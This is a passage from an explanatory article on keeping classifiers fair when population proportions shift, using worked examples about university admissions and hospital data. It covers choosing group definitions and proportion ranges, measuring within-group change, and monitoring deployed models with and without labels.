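The model with false-positive rates of 10% in A and 30% in B is safe until B makes up half of the relevant women. Suppose the safety test uses 2,000 women who fell short of a 3.0, 30% of them from B. At 40% B, the model's true rate is 18% and the 95% upper bound would typically be about 19.5%, within the 20% cap. At 50% B, the true rate is exactly 20% and the bound would typically be 21.7%, above the cap. The model has an even chance of passing only if Q stops at about 42% B. With 20,000 women, Q could extend to about 47% B with the same chance of passing.

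The university can therefore use a wider Q if it collects more data, but only up to the point where the model actually becomes unsafe. If it expects more than half of these women to come from B, it needs a different model. A wide Q is a sensible precaution if last year's admissions procedure is an acceptable fallback after a refusal. If not, a narrower Q with frequent checks may be better.

### Checking a proposed Q against real data

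The best way to judge a method of choosing Q is to apply it to old data and check whether the resulting Q would have contained a population observed later or elsewhere. In Schrouff and colleagues' intensive-care data, for example, men made up 50% of patients in the general units and 65% in the cardiac units. Suppose a hospital had trained a model on the general units, with sex as T, and had to choose Q before seeing any data from the cardiac units.

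It might have looked at other hospital populations. In Pfohl and colleagues' largest database, 43% of patients were men. An interval based on these two populations would have run from 43% to 50% and missed the cardiac units by a wide margin. The table compares it with wider intervals. The last column gives the effective sample size when the safety test weights 1,000 patients from the general units to match the most demanding population in the interval.

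| Proposed share of men | Contains the cardiac units? | Effective size of 1,000 test patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43–50% | No | about 980 |
| 40–60% | No | about 960 |
| 35–65% | Uncertain | about 920 |
| 30–70% | Yes | about 860 |
| 0–100% | Yes | 500 |

The third interval may not contain the true share, which could be slightly above 65%, because the cardiac figure comes from a sample of 10,442 patients and has a margin of error of about one point either way. An interval of 30–70% would have avoided this problem but reduced the effective sample by about a seventh. This loss is small because the training data contain equal numbers of men and women. It was far larger in the Brazilian exam data, where one group was tiny.

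This check covers only the first assumption. Schrouff and colleagues' tests show that the second failed, because patients of the same age and sex had different illnesses and treatments in the two kinds of unit. A guarantee based on the 30–70% interval would therefore not have applied to the cardiac units, even though their share of men was within that interval.

A check of fairness alone would have given a less clear answer. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. A change in the share of men cannot cause this, but chance could, because the general-unit test set had only about 1,760 patients and the standard error of the gap there was roughly 2 points. The much larger gaps between age groups are better evidence.

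### The choice of T

Whether within-group invariance holds depends on how the university or hospital defines the groups. In Pfohl and colleagues' largest database, patients aged 75 to 90 make up 17% of patients, and 4.1% of them die in hospital, compared with 1.7% of everyone else. If their share rose to 30%, overall mortality would rise from 2.1% to 2.4% even if mortality within each age group stayed the same. Importance weights can handle this demographic shift if T is age. If T is sex, the same shift changes mortality among women, men or both, so within-group invariance fails.

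Adding attributes to T can therefore turn a change within groups into a change in their proportions. Similarly, with Ding and colleagues' data, someone who had training data from every state could define T as the combination of race and state. Differences between, say, Black residents of two states would then be differences between known groups. This would not help with a population missing from the training data, such as the Colombian patients.

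Finer groups soon become very small. Pfohl and colleagues' six age bands, two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories would produce 60 combinations. The database has 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 163 died in hospital. If they were spread evenly over the 12 combinations of age and sex, each group would have about 680 patients and 14 deaths. A limit on how often the model fails to predict a death would then depend on about 14 people in each of these groups. The hospital would also have to forecast 60 proportions instead of two.

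A reasonable compromise is to include an attribute in T only if the proportions of its groups are likely to change and the specification's rates differ noticeably between them. If either condition fails, leaving the attribute out does little harm.

Even with a good choice of T, groups will never stay exactly the same. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, suggest a way to measure how much they change. They compared daily sales in ten shops and found that the differences between shops were larger than sampling error would produce, but still roughly followed a normal distribution. This fits a model in which the change consists of many small random changes in how common each kind of case is. The variance of an average from the training data, as an estimate of the deployment average, is then approximately

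(1/n + κ²) × Var(H),

where n is the sample size, H is the quantity being averaged and κ measures the strength of the change. More data shrink the first term but not the second. If κ were 0.02, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of at least one percentage point however many people the university tested, as if it had tested only 2,500.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler use the model to improve predictions, not to enforce safety limits. But a university could estimate κ from the differences between past cohorts of the same racial group and add a corresponding allowance to its safety test. It would then assume that the next change within a group will resemble earlier ones, which is a weaker assumption than that nothing changes within a group.

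### What monitoring can reveal

After deployment, the university can measure some of what it had to assume. The racial mix is the easiest to measure, since this requires only each applicant's race. If B's share is near 30%, the university can estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence with about 320 applicants. If the share has moved outside Q, the guarantee no longer applies. The university can then reweight its old labelled data to match the new mix and test the model again, though this still relies on within-group invariance.

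Predictions are also available immediately. The university can therefore monitor demographic parity and disparate impact directly, because neither depends on who goes on to succeed. It can also split a change in the overall rate of favourable decisions into two parts. Write p_t and r_t for the old proportion and rate of group t, and q_t and r′_t for the new ones. The change in the overall rate is

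Σ_t (q_t − p_t) r_t + Σ_t q_t (r′_t − r_t).

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. Suppose the mix goes from 70% A and 30% B to 60% A and 40% B, while the rate stays at 70% in A and falls from 50% to 44% in B. The overall rate falls by 4.4 points, from 64% to 59.6%. The new mix accounts for 2 points and the change within B for 2.4. Since the model is the same, the rate in B fell because applicants from B now have different features.

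Dividing up a change fairly is harder when many attributes overlap. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's average prediction in terms of subgroups, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among several causes. Its experiments cover 250 changes between pairs of state-and-year populations in US census data.

Error rates are harder to monitor because measuring them requires the true labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead estimates errors by training a second model to predict, from a person's features, how large the first model's error will be. It raises an alarm if the predicted errors grow. The researchers trained models on individual states' 2014 census data and tested the method on the other states over five years, which gave 250 deployment populations for each model. They report that the method detected harmful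 changes effectively.

The second model learns from old labels, so it can detect an increase in applicants like those the first model got wrong, but not a drop in how often applicants with the same features succeed, because their features have not changed. Liu and colleagues found that this second kind of change is the most common in tabular data.

Detecting a change in the false-positive rate takes many new labels. Suppose the university wants to check whether the rate among women in B is still 30%, to within 5 percentage points. It needs labels for about 320 women from B whose GPA fell short of 3.0. If B makes up 30% of applicants, and one in five applicants from B is a woman with a GPA below 3.0, the university must collect labels for about 5,400 applicants. The labels also arrive late, since the GPA covers three semesters.

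The university observes the GPA only of students it admits. If it rejects everyone with an unfavourable prediction, it will never learn how many of them would have succeeded, so it cannot calculate a false-positive rate. It can calculate how many admitted students fall short, but that is a different quantity. To monitor the original specification, it would have to admit some applicants regardless of the prediction, ideally a small random sample.

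Published summaries from other institutions can partly make up for missing labels. If a similar university reports the share of students in each racial group who reach a GPA of 3.0, a large difference from the training data would be a warning that students in the same group differ between the two populations. Zhang and Rothenhäusler's method needs only subgroup counts and averages of this kind from the new population.

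As of December 2026, there appears to be no published report of Shifty or a similar method in live use. The tests of Shifty's guarantee used resampled or reweighted data, so its failure rate under real changes remains unknown. Census data would allow a much more realistic test. Researchers could choose Q for each state using only figures available in 2014, train Shifty on that year's data, and check the model against the same state's population in 2018. For each unsafe model, they could determine whether the new proportions were outside Q or the groups themselves had changed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, provides 15 more tabular tasks with changes in population that researchers could use for the same kind of test.
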